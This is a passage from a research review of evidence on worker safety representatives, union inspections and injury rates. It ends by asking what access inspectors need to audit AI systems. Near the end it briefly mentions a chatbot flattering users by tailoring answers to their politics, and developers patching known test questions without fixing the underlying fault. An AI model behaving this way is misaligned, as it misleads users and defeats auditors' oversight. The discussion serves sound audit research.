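More recent figures from construction point the other way. ILEPI's *Unions and Construction Health and Safety* (2021) analysed about 37,000 OSHA inspections from 2019 and found 34% fewer violations per inspection at union sites than at non-union sites. Employees' complaints more often led to inspections at non-union sites. Union sites may have been safer, but the number of violations cited depends on both how many hazards exist and how thoroughly people look for them. A union can lower the count by persuading the employer to fix hazards, or raise it by pointing them out to the inspector.

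### Workplaces where a union narrowly won or lost

American workers usually gain a union by voting for one in an election held by a federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board. If the union wins more than half the votes, the board certifies it as the workers' representative in bargaining. In *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, Sojourner and Yang (2022) used these elections to find workplaces that differed little except in whether they had a certified union.

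The method, a regression discontinuity design, compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it. A workplace where 80% vote for a union probably differs in many ways from one where 20% do. But a workplace where 51% vote for it should closely resemble one where 49% do, because a few absences could have reversed either result. If OSHA later treats the two groups differently, union certification is the most likely cause.

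In the model, an outcome Y, such as the number of inspections a year, equals τD + f(X) + δW + e. D is 1 if the union won the election and 0 if it lost, and X is its share of the vote. The term f(X) allows Y to change gradually as support for the union rises, W covers what was known about the workplace before the election, and e is everything unmeasured. The effect of certification is τ, the jump in Y at 50% of the vote. The estimate is sound only if nothing else that affects Y jumps at the same point.

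Sojourner and Yang matched union elections held between 1985 and 2009 with OSHA's records up to 2011. The full sample has 31,052 workplaces, each with at least 20 votes cast and no sign of an earlier union. The main estimates use only the closer elections. Most outcomes are estimated from the 13,830 workplaces where 35% to 65% voted for the union, and violations from the 18,053 where 30% to 70% did.

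| Outcome after the election | Effect of certification | 95% confidence interval | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections per workplace per year | +0.0072 | 0.0006 to 0.0139 | 7.2 more inspections a year per 1,000 workplaces |
| Share of inspections with a union representative present | +7.1 percentage points | 5.3 to 8.9 | About 27 points among inspected workplaces |
| Index of violations | +0.079 standard deviations | 0.010 to 0.148 | 2.2 more violations a year per 100 workplaces |
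| Index of penalties | +0.074 standard deviations | Just below 0 to 0.150 | $139 more a year per workplace |

The sample averaged 30 inspections a year per 1,000 workplaces after the election, so certification raised the rate by about a quarter. The sample's average is well above the national average because unions tend to hold elections in more dangerous industries.

The 7.1-point figure for attendance includes workplaces with no OSHA inspection on record, where the researchers counted the share as zero. Only 26% of the workplaces had an inspection on record, and dividing by 0.26 gives the researchers' estimate of 27 points for those workplaces. Before the election the average share was 2%, which Sojourner and Yang call sobering evidence that workers seldom use their right to take part without a union. That average also counts uninspected workplaces as zero. The share at inspected workplaces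 was probably 8% or more, which is still low.

The extra inspections came entirely from complaints. Complaint inspections rose by 7.4 a year per 1,000 workplaces, while programmed inspections hardly changed. OSHA schedules programmed inspections without regard to unions, so they provide a check on the method. A rise in those too would probably have meant that the two groups of workplaces differed in some other way.

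Union certification did not change the share of inspections that found at least one violation. The additional complaints therefore seem to have been about as well founded as other reasons for inspecting, which is evidence against the worry that new unions send OSHA to workplaces where nothing is wrong. There was weaker evidence that inspectors cited more violations, or more serious ones, at workplaces where they found any. After the researchers adjusted for the number of inspections, the effect on the violations index fell from 0.079 to 0.050 standard deviations. If there were no true effect, a result at least that large would occur about 8% of the time.

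More citations may reflect more hazards rather than better detection. Sojourner and Yang point out that an employer who has to pay higher wages after a union wins might spend less on safety, which would leave more hazards to find.

### How far to trust the election results

The design failed one of its standard checks. If nobody can control the exact result of a close election, the number of workplaces should change smoothly as the union's share of the vote passes 50%. Instead it jumped by far more than chance would explain (t-statistic of 4.14). Earlier research had found that employers and unions can change the vote count after very close elections through legal challenges. Workplaces where the union narrowly won might therefore differ from those where it narrowly lost, for example in how well organised the union was, which could also affect how often workers complain to OSHA.

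The design passed another check. Before the election, workplaces where the union later won narrowly were similar to those where it lost narrowly in their inspections, violations, penalties, size and how dangerous their industries were. The researchers also controlled for each workplace's history, so that any lasting difference between the groups would bias the estimates less. The results were similar when they dropped the closest elections, where manipulation is most likely. These checks make the findings on complaints and attendance fairly convincing, despite the jump. The findings on violations and penalties are less certain because the estimates are so imprecise.

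The effects on inspections, violations and penalties appeared mainly where the union won between 50% and 55% of the vote, and not where it won by more. Sojourner and Yang suggest that a union with strong support can get hazards fixed by other means, while one with a bare majority turns to OSHA. This explanation is plausible but they did not test it, and if it is right, the results apply better to unions with narrow support than to those with strong support.

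Certified unions also don't always become active. Only about half sign a first contract with the employer, and many of the others achieve little. If the whole effect came from the half that did sign, an active union would lead to about 14 extra inspections a year per 1,000 workplaces instead of 7. This is a rough upper guess, because a union without a contract can still help someone write a complaint.

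### Mines that inspectors must visit anyway

Coal mining allows a different comparison because US law requires the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) to inspect every underground coal mine four times a year. Unions have less need to bring inspectors in, so a difference between union and non-union mines is more likely to come from what happens during inspections.

Morantz (2011), in *Does Unionization Strengthen Regulatory Enforcement?*, studied 2,100 underground coal mines between 1995 and 2009, of which 269 had a union for at least part of that time. Inspectors spent longer at small union mines than at similar non-union ones. In the main model, the gap was about 24 hours a quarter at the smallest mines and shrank as mines grew, disappearing at about 115 full-time workers, well below the union-mine average of roughly 200. Inspectors also spent about two percentage points more of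 their inspection time on site at union mines of all sizes.

Although inspections were longer at union mines, inspectors cited a statistically indistinguishable number of violations per quarter at union and non-union mines. In most versions of the model, they found fewer violations per hour at union mines. Union mines may have had fewer violations left to find, or the extra hours may have been unproductive, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

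Quarterly penalties were higher at union mines, by about 26% for the smallest mines, but this is weak evidence of better detection. Morantz traced part of the difference to MSHA's penalty formula, which sorts mines into uneven size bands, because union mines tend to be larger. Inspectors also judged that violations at union mines put more people at risk, possibly because miners there work closer together.

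A 1987 doctoral thesis by Weil, using data mainly from 1982, found larger differences. MSHA cited more violations per inspection at union mines, gave those mines less time to fix the problems and reduced their penalties less on appeal. By the later period the differences in citations and deadlines had disappeared, and Morantz does not establish why.

The results from mines and from close elections are compatible if unions help mainly by bringing inspectors to the workplace. Mines get regular inspections with or without a union, but most other workplaces do not. An AI regulator that seldom examined any particular employer's software would be more like OSHA than MSHA.

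### How representatives find hazards in Queensland's coal mines

Statistical studies show how many violations inspectors cite but seldom how anyone noticed the hazards. Walters, Johnstone and colleagues (2016), in *Safeguarding Workers*, examined this among Queensland's elected site representatives and the mining union's full-time industry representatives. Both write reports on their inspections, as government inspectors do. The researchers read 1,165 of these reports from 19 mines and interviewed 23 current or former representatives and one senior government inspector.

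Workers' representatives and government inspectors both concentrated on serious dangers. More than 90% of the representatives' inspections covered at least one hazard known to kill miners, such as fire, flooding or falling rock. Industry representatives checked the mine's written procedures against actual practice in 12% of their visits, compared with 4% for government inspectors. Both kinds of representative were also more likely than inspectors to talk to workers.

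Checking written procedures against practice could be very important when inspecting software. An employer's documents may state that supervisors can override a scheduling program, while warehouse staff know that supervisors never do. Discovering this discrepancy requires access to both the documents and the staff, but little technical skill.

Site representatives preferred to walk around and talk to people, and seldom read documents, probably because they already knew the mine. Industry representatives said they spent up to half of a visit on paperwork. They also looked for patterns across incidents. One described checking accident reports for repeats, such as four electric shocks within a short period. Some orders to stop work came after faulty equipment had caused an incident at another mine, so representatives who visited several mines could act on a danger before it appeared at the next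 one. A representative who dealt with several employers using the same software could do the same.

Representatives got much of their information from colleagues. About one report in six mentioned a complaint from a worker, and interviews suggested the true proportion was higher. One site representative said that three or four people sometimes came to see him at home in the evening. Some came after a supervisor had ignored the problem, and others because they feared punishment if they raised it at work. Contract workers were the most fearful, even of speaking to a representative. Complaints often led representatives to examine both the problem and the procedure behind it.

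Representatives took years to learn the rules. They constantly referred to a thick volume of mine safety law they called "The Bible", and experienced representatives often claimed to know the requirements better than the managers they negotiated with. Newer ones relied on union training and phone calls to the industry representatives.

Walters and colleagues show that representatives did much the same kind of serious work as inspectors, but not how many additional hazards they found. The reports record what each person examined, and nobody sent a representative and an inspector through the same mine separately to compare what they missed. The evidence is also limited because the miners' union paid for the research and supplied the reports, most of the mines were heavily unionised, and the researchers interviewed no managers.

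Representatives and inspectors also met less often than the law intended. Only a third of the government inspectors' 555 site-visit reports mentioned that a site representative was present. For just over half of the visits between 2009 and 2013, there was no sign that anyone had told the representative about the visit, although the law required it. One representative said he hadn't spoken to an inspector at the mine in twelve months, because managers always notified him on his days off.

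Metal mines in New South Wales lost their full-time workers' representatives in 2004, while coal mines still have them. *Guardians of Mine Safety* (Quinlan, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 48 workers, representatives and union officials from both kinds of mine. Those from metal mines described hazards that remained unresolved for years, little contact with government inspectors and a strong fear of reprisal. None of the metal-mine representatives could recall being notified of an inspector's visit. Coal miners were sometimes afraid too, but they could call in a full-time representative and described close cooperation with inspectors. The contrast is suggestive at best, because mining unions commissioned the report while the law was under review, and coal and metal mines differ in other ways.

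### Representatives who visit small firms

Most workplaces are much smaller than a coal mine and have no safety representative. Sweden's regional representatives are the longest-running attempt to represent workers in such places, and the state pays part of the cost. Frick and Walters (1998), in *Worker representation on health and safety in small enterprises*, called the system a rare example of an effective preventive strategy for small firms. Twenty years later, Walters, Frick and Wadsworth (2018), in *Trade union initiatives to support improved safety and health*, reported many signs that the representatives helped but no evaluation of their effectiveness. Employers mostly found the representatives helpful, but they also complained that the representatives often behaved badly, and they wanted to abolish the system. Sweden's experience shows that such a system can last for decades, but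 because the favourable verdicts come largely from the same few researchers, it shows less clearly how many hazards the system uncovers.

Britain's national inspectorate tested whether independent, roving advisers could take the place of union representatives, because most workers were outside unions or worked where the employer did not recognise one, according to HSE's *The Worker Safety Advisors (WSA) pilot*. Brightmine's *Worker Safety Advisers are go* reports that the advisers received special training and visited workplaces between April and November 2002. They talked to managers and workers, recommended improvements and encouraged them to consult each other.

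In the Worker Safety Advisers pilot, nine advisers worked with 88 employers. Personnel Today's *Worker Safety Advisers pilot proves successful* reported that 75% of the firms changed their approach to health and safety and 73% of employers said awareness had increased. A third said communication had improved, according to Hazards' *Worker safety advisers are a hit!*. These figures do not show how many firms would have changed anyway, or whether the changes addressed serious hazards. The scheme was also voluntary, and employers with the most to hide could refuse to let an adviser in, so it tested outside advice rather than a right to inspect.

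### Why representatives might find more

Representatives could improve detection because they know the workplace, are there when inspectors are not, or know the rules, or because they and their colleagues can speak up more safely. The evidence only partly distinguishes between these explanations.

Protection is the best-supported explanation, although much of the evidence comes from research on complaints. Grittner and Johnson found no sign that immigration enforcement deterred complaints where a union represented the workers. The rise in complaints after close elections fits the same explanation, but it could also have occurred because unions told workers how to complain or filed complaints themselves. Sojourner and Yang cannot distinguish these possibilities.

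Knowledge of the rules probably explains part of the jump in attendance at inspections. The law gave employees the same right to take part before and after the election, whichever side won. Certification gave workers an organisation that knew about the right, could choose someone to use it and could support that person afterwards. Without such an organisation, people might make little use of a new right to inspect AI systems.

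Programmed inspections are the best available test of whether representatives' local knowledge helps inspectors find hazards, because a union does not affect whether OSHA carries them out. If representatives point out hazards that inspectors would otherwise miss, the violations found at these inspections should rise with attendance. After certification, attendance rose by 3 percentage points, again counting uninspected workplaces as zero. The violations index rose by 0.044 standard deviations, but the margin of error was nearly twice as large as the estimate, so the true effect could be zero or negative. Penalties rose by 0.095 standard deviations, an estimate that was only slightly more certain. Even a precise result would be hard to interpret, because a union may already have persuaded the employer to fix hazards, leaving fewer for the inspector to find.

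None of the studies measures the value of continuous presence, which would require knowing when each hazard arose and how long it went unnoticed. Swedish regional representatives and British advisers visited only occasionally, so if they found useful things, daily presence cannot be essential. It may still matter for hazards that come and go, such as a work rate that software raises only on busy days.

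To isolate the effect of the right to inspect, researchers would need to compare similar unions working under different rules. They can now do this in Australia, because Queensland has ended most unannounced visits by union officials and New South Wales has not. Records of what officials found in each state before and after the change would show how much finding problems depends on arriving unannounced.

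## Whether workplaces with representatives have fewer injuries

If representatives notice hazards that others miss, and employers then remove those hazards, workplaces with representatives should have fewer injuries than similar workplaces without them. For years, British officials said that workplaces with representatives had fewer than half as many injuries.

### The claim that union committees halve injuries

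The figure came from Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995), who used a 1990 national survey of British workplaces. It was the first national survey anywhere to record both injuries and how each workplace managed safety, according to Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004) in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*. Reilly and colleagues sorted 432 private manufacturing plants by who dealt with safety. In some, management decided alone. Others had a joint committee of managers and workers, and unions chose all, some or none of its worker members.

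After adjusting for size, industry, region and workforce, Reilly and colleagues estimated 10.6 injuries a year per 1,000 employees where management handled safety alone. Where unions chose all the worker members of a safety committee, the estimate was 5.7 (54%) lower.

However, plants whose safety committees had no union-chosen members did almost as well, with 4.9 fewer injuries per 1,000. Those with some union-chosen members had only 3.4 fewer. If unions were what made committees effective, the mixed committees should have come between the other two. Reilly and colleagues cited the result for committees without union-chosen members in arguing that the law should require committees in non-union workplaces.

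Official documents in 1999 and 2000 credited union representatives and joint committees with "over 50% fewer injuries". In 2003 the Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw British safety policy, said that organisations with union committees had injury rates 50% below average. That was a different comparison, which the study did not support. The manufacturing average was 5.3 injuries per 1,000, and the estimate for all-union committees works out at 4.9, about 8% lower.

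Officials also used the study to support new regulations. Before the 1996 rules on consulting workers without union representation, they assumed that an employer who simply spoke to employees individually would reduce injuries by about a third. They took that figure from plants where workers did have a representative, though no committee. The estimate for those plants was also not statistically significant.

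### Trying to reproduce the result

Nichols and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same survey. Their 436 plants closely resembled the original 432, but many of the results changed. The estimated injury rate where management acted alone fell from 10.6 to 5.1. Only plants with one kind of committee still had a significantly lower rate, and there were just 12 of them. Industry estimates also changed, and the rate in office-machinery plants fell from 11.3 to 1.5.

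The likely cause was that the model had 42 variables for little more than 430 plants. Some categories contained only a handful of plants, so reclassifying a few could greatly change an estimate. Nichols and colleagues therefore simplified the model, using three industry groups and comparing two types of plant, those that had any joint arrangement and those where management acted alone. They also analysed a later survey, from 1998.

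| Analysis | Injuries per 1,000, management alone | Injuries per 1,000, joint arrangement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, 1990 survey | 10.6 | 4.9 (unions choose all worker members) | −54% |
| Replication, 1990 survey | 5.1 | 4.5 (unions choose all worker members) | −12% |
| Simplified model, 1990 survey | 3.4 | 2.9 (any arrangement) | −15% |
| Simplified model, 1998 survey | 16.3 | 15.6 (any arrangement) | −4% |
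| Simplified model adjusted for reverse causation, 1998 survey | 36 | 26 (any arrangement) | −28% |

The 15% difference was not quite statistically significant. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 29% fewer injuries to 1% more. The 4% difference could easily be due to chance. Rates are higher in the 1998 survey mainly because it used a wider definition of injury.

Committees may affect injuries, but injuries may also lead plants to set up committees. For the last row of the table, Nichols and colleagues tried to account for this by using average pay to help predict which plants would have joint arrangements. The method works only if pay is connected with injuries solely through those arrangements, which is doubtful because firms that pay well may also spend more on safety.

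Other researchers who used the 1998 survey got mixed results. Fenn and Ashby (2001), for example, found more reported injuries and illnesses where unions and joint arrangements existed. Nichols and colleagues concluded only that safety should not be left to management alone. Their conclusion is more credible because the government's Health and Safety Executive paid for the research and had repeated the stronger claim. Walters also held a professorship named after the Trades Union Congress, the British union federation.

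The same three researchers published another study of British manufacturing in 2007. In *Coal Mine Safety*, Morantz (2013) lists it among studies of particular industries, most of which found no statistically significant reduction in accidents where there was a union.

### Why union workplaces can look more dangerous

The weak British results are typical. Donado (2013), in *Why Do Unionized Workers Have More Nonfatal Occupational Injuries?*, collected 43 estimates from 25 studies in several countries. Five showed significantly fewer injuries with a union, 16 showed significantly more, and 22 showed no clear difference. All 16 estimates that showed more injuries were for non-fatal ones. Of the 11 estimates for deaths, four showed significantly fewer with a union and the other seven showed no clear difference.

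Selection bias could explain part of this pattern, since a workplace may have had many injuries before the union arrived. Litwin (2000), in *Trade Unions and Industrial Injury in Great Britain*, argued that unions form in accident-prone workplaces and then reduce injuries there. But the analysis of injury rates excluded every workplace without injuries, 62% of those surveyed, so it missed the effect of any union that had prevented injuries entirely.

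Reporting bias is the other common explanation. The number of recorded injuries equals the number that happen multiplied by the share reported. Suppose a union cuts injuries from 100 to 80 a year and raises the share reported from 60% to 80%. Recorded injuries then rise from 60 to 64, even though fewer injuries happened.

There is direct evidence that unions improve injury reporting. OSHA requires American nursing homes to submit their injury data, but only 40% did so between 2016 and 2021. *The Effect Of Labor Unions On Nursing Home Compliance* (Dean, McCallum and colleagues, 2023) found that two years after unionising, homes were 31 percentage points more likely than non-union homes to submit the data. The study did not compare injury rates. David Michaels, a co-author, headed OSHA when it issued the rule, according to George Washington University's *Unionized Nursing Homes 78% More Likely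 to Report Workplace Injury and Illness*.

Instead of employers' records, Donado used a long-running survey of Americans who were aged 14 to 22 in 1979. Interviewers asked them privately whether they had been hurt at work, so employers could not leave injuries out. Between 1988 and 2000, union members were 57% more likely to report an injury than comparable non-members. When Donado compared the same people during periods in and out of a union, they were still 34% more likely to report an injury while in one.

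This is the best evidence that differences in reporting don't explain the whole gap. The gap was also larger for severe injuries, at 70% for those that kept people off work for at least five days. If it arose because union members are better at recognising that work caused an injury, it should be smaller for severe injuries, which anybody would recognise. Donado concedes that this test is imperfect, because union members may find it easier to take time off.

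The survey gives more support to selection. In the 1988 interviews, people also rated how dangerous and unhealthy their jobs were, and accounting for those ratings reduced that year's gap by around 45%. Following the same person over time does not fully solve the problem, because someone who joins a union by changing jobs may also move to more dangerous work. Even so, none of Donado's tests showed that unions reduced non-fatal injuries.

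### Serious injuries and deaths in coal mines

Morantz dealt with reporting bias by separating injuries that are hard to hide from those that are easy to miss or dispute. Working with a doctor, she defined traumatic injuries as deaths and visible harm from a single accident, such as fractures, amputations, burns and deep cuts. All other injuries were non-traumatic, including repetitive-motion injuries whose cause is often uncertain. If union mines differed from non-union mines mainly by reporting more of their injuries, they should compare best on deaths, worse on traumatic injuries and worst on non-traumatic ones.

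The study covered about 2,600 underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010, and its results followed that order.

| Outcome | Union mines compared with similar non-union mines |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 65% fewer (95% confidence interval 29% to 83%) |
| Traumatic injuries | 24% fewer (14% to 32%) |
| All injuries | 15% more |
| Non-traumatic injuries | 35% more |

Someone who looked only at total injuries would conclude that union mines were more dangerous. Donado suggests that deaths might also fall while injuries rise because safety measures make some fatal accidents survivable, but this cannot explain much here. The mines recorded 353 deaths and about 78,000 injuries, so even if every death that unions prevented had become an injury, total injuries would hardly have changed.

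The difference in traumatic injuries was largest, at about 30%, among the biggest quarter of mines, and there was no reliable difference among the smaller half. This is evidence against government inspectors having produced the benefit, because the extra time they spent at union mines was mostly at small ones. A more likely explanation is the miners' own safety committees, which carried out inspections and could close dangerous sections under the union's contract. But Morantz did not measure what individual committees did, so the data cannot confirm this.

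The benefit also appeared late. Between 1993 and 1998, traumatic injuries were only 8% lower at union mines, which could be chance, but in both later periods they were more than 30% lower. Morantz thinks the most likely reason is that the union needed years to train enough people to use their rights well. A union official told her that building a strong safety culture can take a generation. If so, an evaluation done two or three years after people gain a right to inspect AI systems could miss most of its effect.

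Selection remains a problem because the study mainly compares different mines. Morantz argues that dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, which would make the true benefit larger than her estimates. But owners who spend least on safety may also be the best at keeping unions out, which would make the true benefit smaller, though she knew of no research confirming this. At the 164 mines that gained or lost a union, traumatic injuries were about 10% lower under the union, a difference that could be due to chance, and deaths were 62% lower. Morantz puts little weight on either figure because more than half of these mines went through a major disruption around the time they gained or lost the union.

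### Injuries after union elections

*Labor Unions and Workplace Safety* (Li, Rohlin and Singleton, 2022) dealt with selection as Sojourner and Yang did, by comparing workplaces where a union narrowly won an election with those where it narrowly lost, before and after the vote. It found no detectable effect of unionisation on the average rate of recorded accident cases.

The study did find that unionisation shifted rates downwards among workplaces that were already fairly safe, with fewer than two cases a year per 100 full-time workers. Very low rates became more common, most clearly in manufacturing and where the union represented many workers. The results were inconclusive for workplaces with high rates, where there is most to gain.

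These findings do not rule out a larger benefit. Employers keep the injury records, so if unions both reduced injuries and improved reporting, the two changes could cancel out in the average. Employers may also improve safety because an election is happening, whether or not the union wins. *Labor Unions and Occupational Safety* (Li, Rohlin and Singleton, 2017), an earlier working paper, followed manufacturing plants through union elections held between 1999 and 2010. Over five years, injuries serious enough to cause absence, restricted duties or a job transfer fell from 8.76 to 5.67 per 100 full-time workers where the union won, and fell similarly where it lost.

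Injuries fell both at plants where the union narrowly won and at plants where it narrowly lost, which Li and colleagues attribute to the threat of a union. If they are right, comparing the two groups understates the effect of unions. But every plant in the study held an election, so an industry-wide fall in injuries could explain some of the improvement. Injury rates were fairly stable before the votes, so an industry-wide trend is less likely to be the whole explanation.

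Counting deaths instead of injuries would avoid most of the reporting problem, but deaths are too rare to study easily in ordinary workplaces. Sojourner (2014), in *Effects of Unionization on Workplace Safety*, also used union elections and could not tell whether unions had little effect on deaths or the measure was too unreliable to show an effect. Zoorob (2018) looked at American "right to work" laws, which stop unions from requiring the workers they represent to pay fees, and concluded that the loss of union members under these laws had raised workplace deaths by 14.2%. That figure also reflects unions' other work, such as lobbying for safety laws.

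### Construction firms in Ontario

Two studies from the Canadian province of Ontario found clearer benefits. Both used compensation claims from industrial, commercial and institutional construction, which covers building factories, offices and schools. The first covered 2006 to 2012 and found that unionised firms had 14% fewer claims for injuries that kept somebody off work. *Unionisation and injury risk in construction* (Robson, Landsman and colleagues, 2021) covered 2012 to 2018 and found 25% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval of 20% to 29%.

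The difference grew with the size of the firm, from none at firms with fewer than five workers to about 25% at those with five to 49 full-time workers and 44% at those with at least 50. As in American coal mines, the benefit was greatest where a union had the most people to draw on.

The first study had also found that unionised firms had more claims for injuries that needed medical treatment but no time off, which is what better reporting would produce. In the later data, unionised firms had 80% more of these claims, but after Robson and colleagues adjusted for each firm's type of work, location and size, the difference was only 4%, which could be due to chance. It would have been 16% if they had kept the first study's broader size categories. Some of what looks like better reporting may therefore be a difference between large and small firms.

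Lost-time claims are an imperfect measure of injuries because a firm can avoid one by finding light duties for an injured worker, and unionised firms may be better at this. All claims together were only 5% lower at unionised firms. The figure for severe injuries, such as major fractures and amputations, is safer to quote because these are harder to reclassify. They were 16% lower, with a confidence interval of 4% to 27%.

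The Ontario Construction Secretariat, which represents unions and unionised contractors, paid for both studies. According to the Institute for Work & Health's *Union firms have lower lost-time claim rates, study in ICI construction confirms* (2021), the research was not designed to find out why unionised firms had fewer lost-time injuries. It also left out deaths, which were too few to analyse. The Secretariat's press release, *Unionized Construction Work is Safe Work* (2021), gave reductions of 31% for lost-time claims and 29% for severe injuries. These match the figures before adjustment for differences between firms. The adjusted reductions were 25% and 16%.

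### How large the benefit might be

Representatives plausibly reduce serious injuries by between zero and about 30%. The evidence doesn't support the claim that they halve injuries. The top of the range comes from large coal mines after the late 1990s, when the union had trained many of its members. The bottom comes from very small firms and from the average American workplace after a close union election. Estimates for British manufacturing fall between the two but have wide margins of error. The fall in deaths at union coal mines was larger, but only 75 deaths occurred at those mines, and no other industry has shown a comparable result.

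This range is not directly comparable with the 4% to 9% for unprompted government inspections, because an inspection is a single event and a union is present all year. The evidence on unions is also weaker, because nobody has assigned unions or safety representatives to workplaces at random.

An inspection right by itself would probably prevent fewer injuries than a union does. *Uneven Protection at Work During COVID-19*, a 2026 paper on Ontario, reviews research on joint safety committees, which work best when their worker members have union support, time for training and a way to bring in the authorities if the employer does nothing. Some committees exist only on paper, and workers may not know who represents them.

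### When more recorded harm means better detection

Reporting bias would also affect attempts to judge inspection rights by counting AI incidents. Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly cuts 100 people's payments each year, and ten of those people notice and report it. Claimants' representatives then gain a right to inspect the software. The agency corrects some of the faults they find, and wrongful cuts fall to 60 a year. Half of the people affected now notice and report the error, so recorded incidents rise from ten to 30 even though actual harm has fallen by 40%.

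Supporters of inspection rights could also make the opposite mistake and present every increase in reports as a success, when an increase may mean that the software has become worse. The number of reports alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Morantz's method suggests one way to distinguish them, which is to count obvious harms separately. A person whose benefits stop entirely will notice, but someone whose payment is 3% too low may not. If most of the increase comes from small errors while complete stoppages become rarer, better detection is the more likely explanation. The comparison works less well for harms that are never obvious to the person affected, such as a loan refused because of a faulty score.

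An independent reviewer could check a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody had complained about, to estimate the true error rate. Comparing that estimate with the number of complaints would show what share of errors people report. The reviewer would need to take samples both before and after the inspection right began, because reports from the earlier period omit errors that nobody noticed.

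Regulators would also need to set penalties carefully. Employers already have reasons to under-report injuries, including higher insurance premiums and the risk of an inspection. Fining deployers according to how many AI incidents they recorded would give them a similar reason to discourage complaints, and the deployers that listened to affected people would pay the largest fines.

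## What has to be opened to inspect an AI system

A safety representative can spot an unguarded press by walking through a workplace, but not an unfair scheduling rule. Workers see their own shifts and perhaps a few colleagues', but not why one person kept a Saturday shift and another lost it. Anyone who wants to find the rule has to open something, such as a settings page, a database or the model itself. What they can detect depends on which of these the law lets them open and which firm holds it.

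### Kinds of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that examiners of AI systems need to see more than outputs. They distinguish four kinds of access. Black-box access lets examiners only give a system inputs and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate results it computes for each input), and lets examiners retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers material about the system, such as documents, source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

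For affected parties, that last category is too broad to be useful because it includes both a one-page notice and a collection of millions of training records. The table below divides the material into narrower categories, roughly in order of depth.

| Material | Harms it can reveal | Skill needed | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices and documents | Surveillance; decisions that no human reviews | Careful reading | Deployer |
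| Settings and targets | Excessive pace; surveillance | Knowledge of the work | Deployer |
| Logs of decisions | Discrimination; wrong decisions; excessive pace | Statistics | Deployer, or developer if it hosts the system |
| Black-box testing | Unsafe advice; wrong decisions; some discrimination | Test design | Whoever runs the system |
| Evaluation results | Errors and unsafe advice that the developer already knew about | Some statistics | Developer |
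| Source code | Wrong decisions from faulty formulas; undisclosed data collection | Programming | Developer |
| Training data | Discrimination copied from past decisions | Data analysis | Developer |
| Model internals | Concealed behaviour; unsafe advice that testing misses | Machine-learning research | Developer |

### Documents, settings and logs

Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* calls on companies to publish a register of every algorithm that affects how they manage workers. Each entry would explain in plain language what the algorithm is for, where its data comes from, how much each input counts and who can review its decisions. If an input is a score that another algorithm calculated, such as a "reliability score", the company would have to explain that score too, because its name alone discloses almost nothing.

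Anyone could read such a register, and it might expose surveillance immediately, for example if the inputs included workers' locations outside working hours. But the company writes the register, so somebody still has to compare it with what happens in practice, as Queensland's industry representatives do with mine procedures.

Settings are often more informative about pace. Suppose a warehouse's software sets a target of 120 items an hour, or one every 30 seconds. A software engineer might think that was reasonable, but a picker who knows that walking to the shelf, finding the item and scanning it takes 35 seconds can work out that nobody can manage more than about 103. The Policymaker's *Digitisation, not dehumanisation*, an article that supports the New South Wales law, warns of systems that push work to a pace impossible even for committed workers. An inspector could establish that harm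 by timing the work and comparing it with the target. The settings page may also show how many idle minutes trigger a warning and whether a supervisor can override the schedule.

Logs record what the system decided, about whom and when, and they are the best source for comparing how it treats different groups. But a log of cancelled shifts leaves out shifts the software never offered, so similar cancellation rates can hide an unfair allocation. Employers may also have no record of workers' ethnicity or disability, in which case the inspector has to get that information elsewhere, perhaps from a union survey.

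### Tests, code, data and internals

In a black-box test, an inspector might invent two workers with identical records, change one worker's age and see whether the schedule changes. Logs cannot isolate a cause as clearly. But the test can miss indirect discrimination. If the software gives fewer shifts to people with long commutes, and older workers live further away, changing the age has no effect even though older workers get fewer shifts. The logs would show that difference, so an inspector investigating discrimination needs both the test and the logs.

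Testing also suits chatbots, such as one that tells staff how to store chemicals or claimants how to appeal. The inspector asks many questions and checks the answers. The chatbot's users know which questions come up in practice and how people phrase them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) makes the related point that outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests.

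Casper and colleagues point out that an inspector who knows what the developer has already tested can concentrate on the rest. The developer's evaluation results can also show that the developer knew about a fault before selling the software.

Source code is most useful when people wrote the rule by hand. A programmer could read a pay formula and find that it drops the last few minutes of each shift. In a system that learned from data, a harmful rule is spread across the weights, and the code mainly shows how the developer trained it. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input and output testing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is more plausible for learned models than for handwritten formulas.

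Training data can explain where a bias came from. If the developer trained the scheduler on managers' past cancellations, it may have learned their favouritism. Casper and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system absorbs biases from training data produced by people who do not represent the wider population.

Model internals can provide evidence that outputs cannot. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users by adapting its answers to their politics. Testers can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but they can't test every conversation. If researchers could not recover a user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot does not adapt its answers in this way. Recovering the user's politics would prove less, because a model can represent a fact without using it in a decision.

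### How much depth an inspection needs

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that black-box tests can show that a fault exists but cannot guarantee that none does, because nobody can try every input. The results also depend on what the tester thinks to ask, and a developer who knows the questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. A tester with access to the system's internals can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to an input are most likely to make it fail. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about tests for dangerous abilities, where missing one rare failure could be serious.

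mathbabe, whose company carries out black-box audits, disagreed in a blog post, *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), describing the paper as the strange result of academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) took a position between the two. They argued that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and has its own advantages, since it works whatever the system's design and the results show how the system would behave in use.

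In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, how much of the target system it could see and how many queries it could make.

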